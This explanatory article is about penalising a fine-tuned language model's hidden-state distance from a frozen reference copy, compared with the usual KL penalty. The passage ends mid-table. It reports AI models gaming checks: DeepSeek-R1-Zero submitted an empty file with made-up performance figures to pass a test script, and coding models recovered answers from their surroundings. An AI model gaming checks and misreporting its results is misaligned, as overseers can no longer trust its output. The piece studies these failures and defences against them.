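# Penalising hidden-state distance from a frozen pre-RL model during fine-tuning

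## Fine-tuning, the frozen copy and the usual output penalty

A hidden-state penalty is a term that developers add to a neural network's training objective to keep its internal activations close to those of an earlier copy of the network. They use it during fine-tuning, when a model already trained on a very large body of text trains further on something narrower, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning works well but tends to have unintended effects on the model. In reinforcement learning, the standard safeguard is a different penalty, which compares the probabilities that the current model and the earlier copy assign to the next piece of text. Most of the direct evidence on the hidden-state penalty comes from supervised fine-tuning and the training of reward models, so it is still unclear how well the method carries over to reinforcement learning of a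 language model.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers share a design but have different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer then adds to that vector, using an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens and a small feed-forward network that processes the result. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a 500-token answer produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers.

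Only the last layer's hidden states feed the output directly. After a rescaling step, the unembedding matrix turns a token's final-layer hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1 8B). The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

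### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make each next token in those answers more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answers (on-policy samples) and a reward function scores them, so training needs no example answers. The update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check such as software tests. GRPO, a common algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the others.

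Both methods change the weights, and with them the hidden states at every layer and the output probabilities. Neither objective alone limits how far any of these can move. To set a limit, developers need a fixed point to measure from, so they save a copy of the model before training starts and never update it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this reference model as typically a snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The reference model needs only forward passes, with no gradients, but it still has to process every answer the policy generates, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

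### Why developers keep the model near its starting point

One worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task its developers intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a clear example from a five-step machine-learning pipeline task, where a script checked that the submission contained a model file and three performance figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, worked out that it never loaded the model file, and passed the check by submitting an empty file with plausible, made-up figures.

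R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, exploited flaws like this in 13.9% of Thaman's tests. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but had mostly supervised fine-tuning, did so in 0.6%. Their whole post-training pipelines differ, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Nearly every coding model in the test tried to recover the answer from its surroundings instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

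With a learned reward model, the problem develops more gradually. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough optimisation against it will expose the places where the approximation fails. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this over-optimisation and cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. If over-optimisation goes far enough, the policy can repeat text, switch languages or write tidy-looking mathematics with wildly wrong answers.

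The other worry is forgetting. Training on a new task can degrade abilities the model already had, including what it learned from alignment training, such as refusing harmful requests. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour among the things that can get worse. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, and measured 15 aspects of their alignment before and after. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, about as often for the better as for the worse, while reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53.

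That comparison has a confound, since the reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty and the plain supervised runs did not. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use without the penalty. Reinforcement learning still caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. They argue that the model already gives a reasonable probability to any on-policy sample, so each update shifts probability among nearby options, whereas a supervised dataset can pull the model anywhere.

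If reinforcement learning already limits forgetting on its own, a penalty of this kind has less forgetting to prevent than it does in supervised fine-tuning. Results from supervised experiments may therefore overstate how much it would help in reinforcement learning.

### The KL penalty

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it equals zero only when the two are identical. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, x for a prompt, y for an answer and r for the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

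E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over answers that the policy generates. The penalty coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. The divergence is also an average over the policy's own answers:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

The KL penalty is easy to estimate by sampling an answer, computing its log-probability under both models and subtracting one from the other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that the penalty can be folded into the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise r′ = r − β(log π − log π₀) in place of r.

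The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which means the calculation runs token by token. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and the two models gave them these probabilities at one position in an answer:

| Next token | Reference model | Policy | ln(policy ÷ reference) | Times policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
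| no | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.693 | −0.104 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.386 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to 0.203, the KL divergence at this position. A training run often uses only the token that the policy drew, so it would record 0.470 for "yes" and −1.386 for "maybe", and over many draws the recorded values average out to 0.203. With β = 0.05, the fixed value that Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives for open-instruct, a public training codebase, the average penalty at this position is about 0.01. A hundred tokens that diverged this much would bring the total penalty to about 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer in a setup that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

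The penalty is asymmetric. It is large when the policy gives high probability to a token that the reference model gave very low probability. If the reference model had given "yes" a probability of 0.01, for example, the log ratio for that token would be 4.38. The penalty is much smaller when the policy drops a token that the reference model gave high probability, because the policy then rarely samples that token.

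Korbak and colleagues also show what goes wrong without the penalty. The plain objective is at its maximum when the model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and this would be true even of a perfect reward function. With the penalty, the best possible policy is a reweighted version of the reference model:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

At β = 1, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 2.7 in probability over an answer with a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the frozen model.

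The same term can be added to a supervised loss. When Elcock and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.5 in supervised runs on two of their models, the average alignment drift fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. Some improvements also shrank, because the term penalises any departure from the reference model, including helpful ones.

How common the output penalty still is depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. In his book, Lambert calls it the most popular way to control optimisation in training from human feedback as of 2026. For tasks with automatic checks, many developers have dropped it. His lecture lists two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, whose training recipes have no KL term against a reference model. It also covers TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal. TMax's developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered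 the reward, and they set β to zero.

Lambert's reason is that automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That seems optimistic for coding agents, since models in Gui's and Thaman's tests readily tried to game the checks. But those tests don't show that a KL penalty would have stopped them. In Thaman's benchmark, closing the loopholes in the environment cut exploits by 88% without hurting task performance.

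### Comparing what happens inside

The KL penalty applies only to the final probabilities. To penalise differences in internal computation instead, developers feed the same text to both models, record the hidden states at certain layers, and add a term to the training loss that grows with the distance between the two models' hidden states.

A model's distance from the frozen copy can be measured in its weights, hidden states or outputs. In the weights, the distance is the size of the change to the model's parameters, regardless of its effect on any particular text. In the hidden states, it is the difference between the intermediate vectors that the two models compute for the same text. In the outputs, it is the difference between their next-token probabilities.

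These distances can disagree. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute nearly the same thing. Behaviour and hidden states can also change differently. In the supervised runs of Elcock and colleagues, some alignment scores fell early and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving further from where they had started. Overall, however, changes in the two were correlated. The researchers found internal directions for seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the evidence), and shifts in those directions correlated with shifts in behaviour at up to 0.95. This is a reason to think that hidden states are worth monitoring, but a correlation can't show whether keeping them from changing would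 also keep behaviour from changing.

The idea of keeping a network's hidden states close to their earlier values is older than today's language models. It comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, and from distillation, in which one network trains to reproduce the outputs or activations of another. In 2016 Jung and colleagues proposed "less-forgetting learning", which keeps a network's last-layer features close to their old values while it learns something new. Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting, from the same period, matched the old network's outputs instead. Mukhoti and colleagues built on this work with LDIFS, a method for image models that penalises the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned networks' features at several depths.

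Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) applied LDIFS to language models in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They added it to the supervised loss as a possible defence against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced ANCHOR, a hidden-state penalty for training reward models, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applied the approach to robotics, with models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

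## How the hidden-state penalty is computed

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of text, such as prompts with example answers. The trained model processes the tokens and produces its ordinary task loss, and the reference model processes exactly the same tokens. At each anchored layer, meaning each layer that the developers have chosen to include in the penalty, the training code takes the two models' hidden states for every token and subtracts one from the other. It squares the differences, sums or averages them into a single number, multiplies that number by the penalty coefficient λ, and adds the result to the task loss:

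total loss = task loss + λ × distance

Both models must process the same text because a hidden state depends on its token and all the tokens before it. If each model wrote its own answer, the distance would reflect differences in wording as well as weights.

Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would change the total loss. It runs only through the trained model and treats the reference model's hidden states as constants. If h is a hidden state in the trained model and h₀ is its counterpart in the reference model, the gradient of λ‖h − h₀‖² with respect to h is 2λ(h − h₀). The pull back towards the reference model is therefore proportional to the distance between h and h₀. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and the update comes entirely from the task loss.

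The penalty's gradient reaches only the layers that produce the anchored hidden state. With a single anchor at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the penalty does not constrain layers 17 to 32.

### Two published formulas

Kaczér and colleagues used the language-model version of LDIFS in supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They joined the hidden states from the selected layers, at all token positions, into one vector. The penalty was the squared Euclidean distance between the trained model's vector x and the reference model's vector x₀.

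ANCHOR, from Le and colleagues, applies to reward models. A large reward model learns from a smaller one's preference labels, and each training example has two candidate responses to the same prompt. A mask, m, equals 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens and padding (filler that makes the texts in a batch equal in length). The formula divides the total squared difference in hidden states by the number of response tokens and by d, the number of dimensions in a hidden state. The code adds the results for the two responses.

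| | LDIFS for language models | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖x − x₀‖² | Σₜ mₜ‖hₜ − h₀ₜ‖² ÷ (d Σₜ mₜ) |
| Anchored layers | every fifth layer | the last layer by default |
| Tokens | all | response tokens only |
| How the squares combine | sum | mean over tokens and dimensions |
| λ in the main results | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| Training setting | supervised fine-tuning | reward modelling |

Le and colleagues also tried a variant with anchors halfway and three-quarters of the way up the network, which would be layers 16 and 24 of 32. This variant averages the distances across the anchored layers, whereas LDIFS sums the distances across its layers.

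### Why λ depends on the normalisation

Suppose a text has two tokens and a model has hidden states with only four dimensions. After some training, the hidden states at the anchored layer are:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Difference | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| second | (3, 0, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 4 |

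The LDIFS formula gives 1 + 4 = 5. If both tokens belong to the response, the ANCHOR formula divides that sum by two tokens times four dimensions, giving 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625. If the first token belongs to the prompt, the mask removes it and the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Because changes are squared, one change of 2 adds as much to the penalty as four changes of 1.

The sum is larger than the mean by a factor equal to the number of dimensions times the number of tokens. That factor is 8 in this example, but it is 2,048,000 for a 500-token response with 4,096 dimensions, even with one anchored layer. To get the same penalty from a sum as from a mean, developers have to divide λ by this factor. With the larger factor, ANCHOR's λ of 0.0001 would become about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 20 billion times smaller than the 1.0 that Kaczér and colleagues report for LDIFS. Comparing λ values between papers therefore requires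 knowing how each penalty is normalised.

The original LDIFS normalises in another way. Mukhoti and colleagues worked with image models, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. They take the features from five points in the network, flatten each set into one vector and scale that vector to a length of 1 before comparing the models. In the example above, the flattened reference vector has a length of √20 and the trained one a length of √25, and the squared distance between them after scaling is about 0.21. This distance can't exceed 4 at any one point in the network, so the total over five points can't exceed 20. Their λ of 10, which they picked from seven values between 0.01 and 100, multiplies this bounded total.

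The formula that Kaczér and colleagues give for language models has no such scaling, and it is hard to reconcile with their results. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 dimensions, so anchoring every fifth layer covers about five layers. If each number in those hidden states moved by only 0.1, the sum for a 500-token text would be about 90,000, against a task loss of around 1. A penalty that large should have stopped the model from learning much. But the model learned its task about as well as without the penalty, and the results barely changed as λ went from 0.01 to 1.0.

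One explanation is that the experiment's code takes an average that the printed formula leaves out. The same shift would then add only 0.01 to the loss at λ = 1.0, so λ would hardly matter. If so, the experiment may have tested a very weak penalty, and its results would be weaker evidence of what a stronger one would do.

ANCHOR's penalty also looks small. A mean squared difference of 1 in both candidate responses adds 0.0002 to the loss, whereas the preference loss is about 0.69 when the model doesn't yet distinguish between the two responses. Le and colleagues nevertheless found that the hidden states generally drifted less with the penalty than without it. Perhaps the unpenalised hidden states move by much more than 1 per dimension, or some of that movement barely affects the task loss. In either case, even a weak penalty would have an effect.

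The choice between sum and mean also determines how text length affects the penalty. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, two of the datasets that Le and colleagues used. With a sum, the same drift per token would produce a penalty about seven times as large on HelpSteer3 as on Anthropic Helpful. A mean removes this effect, which makes it more reasonable to choose λ on one dataset and keep it for the others, as Le and colleagues did. But with a mean, each token counts for less in a long response. A change confined to one sentence, such as the one in which a model declines a request, adds a tenth as much to the penalty in a 500-token answer as in a 50-token answer.

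### Which tokens to include

The penalty can cover the prompt, the response or both. LDIFS covers both when applied to language models. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and make up about 59% of the tokens in a typical example. In Anthropic Helpful, the share is about 74%. If the penalty were averaged over all tokens, most of it on these datasets would go towards preserving how the model processes questions rather than how it answers them.

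ANCHOR's response mask avoids this. It excludes the hidden states of prompt tokens from the penalty, but the penalty still constrains them indirectly because response tokens draw on the prompt through attention. A change in how the model processes a prompt raises the penalty only if it alters the response's hidden states at the anchored layer.

ANCHOR's mask leaves out the last token of the prompt. A language model predicts each token from the hidden state of the token before it, so it predicts the first word of an answer from this position. The omission does little harm in a reward model, which scores a finished response. In a model that writes answers, however, the first word can determine whether the answer is a refusal. Developers who adapt ANCHOR to such a model should therefore start the mask one token earlier.

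A penalty on prompt tokens alone would have the opposite weakness. The model could process a question just as before and still change its answer after the first word.

Leaving a token out of the loss doesn't keep the model's predictions there fixed, because updates made for other tokens alter the same weights. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) reports this effect in a supervised method that removes tokens from the task loss if the model is very uncertain at them or has diverged from the base model there. To limit the change, the method adds a KL penalty averaged over the removed tokens only. Hidden states depend on the same weights, so they are likely to drift in the same way at any tokens that a hidden-state penalty leaves out.

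### Which texts to compare

Both LDIFS and ANCHOR calculate the penalty on the task data, which is convenient because the model being trained has to process those examples anyway. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the task data can also be enough. When they fine-tuned an image model on satellite photographs and applied the penalty only to those photographs, the model's features also stayed close to the original on pictures of everyday objects and German traffic signs.

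It's unclear whether this carries over to the behaviours developers most want to protect, such as refusing harmful requests. A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so the penalty never measures the hidden states that such requests produce. It preserves those states only if the changes it limits on mathematics are also the ones that would have weakened refusals.

Computing the penalty on task data causes a further problem when the data is flawed. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from the dataset, not from the reference model. If the dataset consists of bad medical advice, the penalty keeps the trained model close to how the reference model processes bad advice written by someone else, not to how it gives good advice. Using task data also conflicts directly with learning, because the penalty discourages change on the same texts where the model has to change.

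The alternative is to compute the penalty on a separate set of texts that show the behaviour to protect. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tried this in supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to be harmful only on medical topics. They used the ordinary task loss on the medical data and calculated the hidden-state penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The penalty was the mean squared difference at each hidden layer, averaged over the layers.

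In the other experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users' proposed answers were always correct. The model became better at mathematics but also agreed more often with users who were wrong. The separate texts in this experiment showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

Computing the penalty on a separate set of examples lets the model change freely on the task and applies the penalty only where developers want the old behaviour. However, it doesn't protect behaviour on inputs unlike those in the set. Azarbal and colleagues found that narrow sets mainly protected closely related topics. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the Gemma model from endorsing wrong answers about them, and examples about capital cities were too distant to help. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers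 call part of their evidence on relatedness anecdotal, so the pattern is tentative. It suggests that developers need some idea in advance of where the damage will appear.

Developers could also apply the penalty to both kinds of text. This would cover more, but it would bring back the conflict with learning.

### What it costs

When the penalty uses task data, most of the extra computation is the reference model's forward pass. Le and colleagues timed a short run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 4.11 minutes with ANCHOR and 3.62 minutes without it, an increase of about 14%. The measurement is rough, and differences of a few per cent may be noise, since another method that adds a term to the loss finished in 3.48 minutes, slightly faster than plain training.

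The figure is still plausible. In estimating the compute needed for a different method, Kaczér and colleagues assume that training on a text takes nine times as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra pass would add about 11%. They call the overhead of LDIFS negligible, which seems to understate it a little for a large training run. Developers discard the reference model after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

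Developers can sometimes reduce the extra compute further. If the highest anchored layer is layer 16 of 32, they can stop the reference model's forward pass there, which halves its compute. If the training run already has a KL penalty, the reference model already processes every text, so getting its hidden states takes almost no extra compute.

The extra memory the penalty requires depends mostly on whether the reference model needs its own copy of the weights. Training all the weights requires a second copy, which takes about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. Ordinary training of such a model can need around 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so the copy adds about an eighth.

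With LoRA, the second copy is unnecessary. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving each original weight matrix W unchanged and training a small addition to it, BA, the product of two thin matrices. In the normal pass the model uses W + BA. If the code switches the addition off, the model uses W alone and becomes the reference model again. Kaczér and colleagues describe this method for the KL penalty, and it also works for hidden states. It requires that W holds the weights of the model that developers want as their reference. If an earlier stage of training also used LoRA, they have to merge that stage's changes into W first.

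Peak memory was 38.66 GB per GPU in the ANCHOR run and 38.71 GB in plain training. Le and colleagues trained with LoRA, and a second copy of the weights would have used much more memory, so their code probably reused the original weights.

The reference model's hidden states also take up memory, because the code has to keep them until it has calculated the distance. For a 500-token text in Llama 3.1 8B, one layer takes about 4 MB at two bytes per number, and all 32 layers take about 131 MB. A batch of 16 such texts would need about 2 GB for all layers. To save memory, both versions of LDIFS use only some of the layers. Le and colleagues give lower memory use and less computation as reasons for anchoring only the last layer by default.

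An exact KL penalty needs about as much space as the hidden states from all layers, since the reference model produces around 128,000 logits for each token. The KL estimate used in reinforcement learning needs only one number per token.

Computing the penalty on a separate set of texts means running the trained model forward and backward on that extra text. But the texts are fixed, so developers can run the reference model over them once and save the hidden states. For 300 examples of 200 tokens each, the hidden states from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take about 18 GB on disk, or 0.5 GB for a single layer. On-policy samples are new at every step, so their reference hidden states can't be saved in advance.

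## What hidden-state distance measures that KL does not

If a language model's last hidden states barely change, its next-token probabilities barely change either, but the hidden states can change a lot while the probabilities stay nearly the same. A hidden-state penalty at the last layer therefore restricts the model more than a KL penalty. The extra restriction is useful only if some of the changes it prevents would eventually have affected the model's behaviour.

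### How hidden-state distance limits KL

Let h₀ be the reference model's last hidden state for a token and h the trained model's. If W is the unembedding matrix, the logits are z₀ = Wh₀ and z = Wh. This simplifies real models, which normalise the hidden state just before multiplying it by W. It also assumes that fine-tuning leaves W unchanged.

Write ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Then

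‖z − z₀‖² ≤ ‖W‖² ‖h − h₀‖²

The remaining step goes from logits to probabilities. Taylor's theorem gives

KL(new ‖ old) = ½ (z − z₀)ᵀ C (z − z₀)

where C = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of the softmax, and p holds the next-token probabilities at some point on the straight line between z₀ and z. The largest eigenvalue of C limits how big this expression can get. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀCv is the variance of v's entries when entry i has probability pᵢ. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so the largest and smallest entries are at most √2 apart. Numbers within a range of √2 have a variance of at most (√2)²/4, which is ½.

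*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also treats this eigenvalue as a variance and arrives at ½. Many earlier papers used 1, and one reported ¼. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that no constant below ½ would be correct, since the value gets arbitrarily close to ½ when two tokens share almost all the probability equally. Putting the steps together:

KL(new ‖ old) ≤ ¼ ‖W‖² ‖h − h₀‖²

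The guarantee is weak in practice. If the last hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B moves by 0.1 in each of its 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance is about 41. Even if ‖W‖ were only 1, the bound on KL at that token would be about 10. In the earlier three-word example, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.80 gave a KL of 0.2. With ‖W‖ still at 1, the bound guarantees a KL below 0.2 only if the typical change per dimension stays below about 0.014.

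The actual KL is usually far lower than the bound, which assumes that the hidden state moves in the direction that increases KL most and that two tokens are about equally likely. If one of the two tokens instead has a probability of 99%, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.02, so a small change in the logits produces at most a twenty-fifth of the KL that the bound allows.

The bound also fails if training changes W, because the probabilities can then change while the hidden states stay the same. LoRA runs usually leave W frozen, but training all the weights changes it. A typical reward model has a small output layer instead of an unembedding matrix. This layer turns the last hidden state into a score, and training has to change it. ANCHOR can therefore keep the last hidden states fairly close to their original values and still leave the model room to learn new scores.

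### Why a small KL doesn't limit hidden-state distance

Take a model with two hidden dimensions, h₁ and h₂, and a vocabulary of two tokens whose logits are (h₁, −h₁). The second dimension has no effect on the output. Here ‖W‖² = 2, and the two kinds of change compare as follows:

| Change in the hidden state | Squared distance | KL(new ‖ old) | Bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ moves by 3 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
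| h₁ moves from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

The change in h₁ raises the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The change in h₂ doesn't affect the output, but its hidden-state penalty is 36 times as large.

Real models have directions much like h₂. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each direction in the hidden state affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, about a dozen directions have almost no effect. They found neurons that write mostly to such directions in several other models too, including LLaMA2 7B. These directions can contribute a lot to a squared distance because, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), they account for a substantial part of the hidden state's length.

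Many models normalise the hidden state by dividing it by its root-mean-square size before applying W, so movement in these directions can still change the output probabilities. Suppose we add this step to the two-token model, start the hidden state at (1, 1), and again move h₂ by 3, to (1, 4). The hidden state is now longer, so the division shrinks h₁ from 1 to 0.34. The first token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.67, which is a KL of 0.16.

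Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that lengthen the hidden state along directions that W nearly cancels, which causes the normalisation to scale down all the logits together. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that this mechanism is absent from versions of GPT-2 without the normalisation. In *Dense SAE Latents*, removing some individual features along these directions changed the model's confidence far more than removing random features did, while removing others had a negligible effect. A hidden-state penalty applies to changes in both kinds of feature.

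KL can also stay small when training changes the logits of unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and training makes it a hundred times more likely. Its logit rises by about 4.6, which adds 21 to the squared distance between the logits, but the KL is only 0.0004. Nearly all of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is very unlikely at any given position, so the logits, and the hidden states behind them, can move a lot while adding very little to the KL.

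If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, then under mild conditions their last hidden states are equivalent up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if the probabilities are only nearly equal, the hidden states need not be close to equivalent in this sense, however small the KL is.

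Their proof builds two models whose hidden states no linear transformation can match, then lengthens the vectors that turn hidden states into logits. As these vectors grow, both models put almost all their probability on the same top label and differ only on labels that get almost no probability. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the models' hidden states never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means they match up to a linear transformation and 0 means they are unrelated.

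The proof shows that two models can have a small KL between them and still have different hidden states, but this is less likely in fine-tuning. The two models in the proof have different output vectors and were never copies of each other, whereas a fine-tuned model starts out identical to its reference model. The paper's experiment with trained networks gives only partial support. Two image classifiers with the same design reached almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their hidden states was only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. However, the KL between the classifiers was about 1.1, which is large, so the experiment shows that models with almost equal performance can have different hidden states, but not that models with a small KL can. The theory covers only the last layer, and the researchers describe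 earlier layers as an open problem.

A follow-up gives more direct evidence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained a "teacher" network to classify images of birds and to make attributes such as crest colour readable from its last hidden state. They then trained "student" networks to match the teacher's output, using either KL or the distance between logits. A simple linear classifier then tried to read the attributes from each network's hidden states:

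| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained with KL | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained with absolute logit distance | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained with squared logit distance | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right, so the KL student had lost nearly all of this information in readable form, even though it classified the birds slightly better than its teacher. Tools that developers use to monitor a model by reading concepts from its hidden states could therefore stop working after fine-tuning, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

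The danger is probably smaller in fine-tuning than in the experiment, because the students had to learn the teacher's hidden states from scratch, while a fine-tuned model starts with them. The experiment did not use language models.

They do prove that if every token's probability stays above some floor τ, the squared distance between logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the multiplier is at least 70 million. A KL of 0.2 would then allow a squared logit distance of 14 million, so the bound barely constrains the logits of a real language model.

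### What a middle layer leaves open

The bound in the first part of this section assumes that only W lies between the hidden state and the logits. If the anchor is at layer 16 of 32, the 16 later layers can still change, so even a distance of zero at layer 16 does not limit the KL.

In the two-token model, suppose a layer after the anchored one originally passes h₁ on unchanged, and training makes it reverse the sign. If h₁ is 2 at the anchored layer in both the frozen and the trained model, the hidden-state distance there is zero. But the logits change from (2, −2) to (−2, 2), the first token's probability falls from 98% to 2%, and the KL is 3.9.

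Freezing the later layers would restore a bound, but a much looser one, because each layer can magnify a difference. If each of 16 layers could double the distance, the squared distance could grow more than 4 billion times before it reached W. Also anchoring the last layer would be simpler. If anchors were placed at every fifth layer, as in LDIFS, a 28-layer model could have them at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, which would leave the last three layers free to change the output.

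Penalising hidden-state distance at a middle layer can still be useful because it preserves the information that later layers receive, even though training may change how they use it.

### What the best policy looks like under each penalty

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has the exact formula that Korbak and colleagues give: the reference model's distribution times exp(r/β), rescaled to add up to 1. Lambert derives it by first putting the reward and the penalty inside one average over the policy's answers:

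E[r − β log(π/π₀)] = −β E[log(π / (π₀ exp(r/β)))]

The values of π₀ exp(r/β) don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution, π*. The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy.

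For example, suppose the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and incorrectly 80% of the time, the rewards for correct and incorrect answers are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The correct answer's weight is 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and the wrong answer's is 0.8. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 shows that the best policy answers correctly about 65% of the time. Raising that probability further would add more to the penalty than to the average reward.

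The formula also implies that the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for answers with equal rewards, whatever the value of β. For example, if two correct solutions have probabilities of 30% and 10% under the reference model, their ratio stays at three to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. They also point out that a network of a given design may be unable to represent π* exactly, so training only approximates it.

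A hidden-state penalty has no such formula, because it depends on how the network computes its policy as well as on the policy itself. In the two-token model without normalisation, the hidden states (0, 0) and (0, 3) produce the same probabilities and earn the same reward, but one is at a squared distance of 9 from the reference model's hidden state and the other is at zero. So π₀, r and λ aren't enough to determine the best policy.

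Each policy has a minimum hidden-state distance, which is the smallest distance at which any setting of the weights produces it. This minimum depends on the network's design and has no simple expression. Developers therefore have to train the model to find out how much reward is lost at a given λ and which of the reference model's preferences are preserved.

### Which distance predicts forgetting

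Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measures of change predict forgetting. Their main test used a small three-layer image network, because they could train it to completion many times. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. The fine-tuning methods included reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and supervised training with several choices of labels. Each method had about 500 runs, counting models saved partway through training. The researchers fitted a curve to forgetting against each measure and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts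 for:

| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
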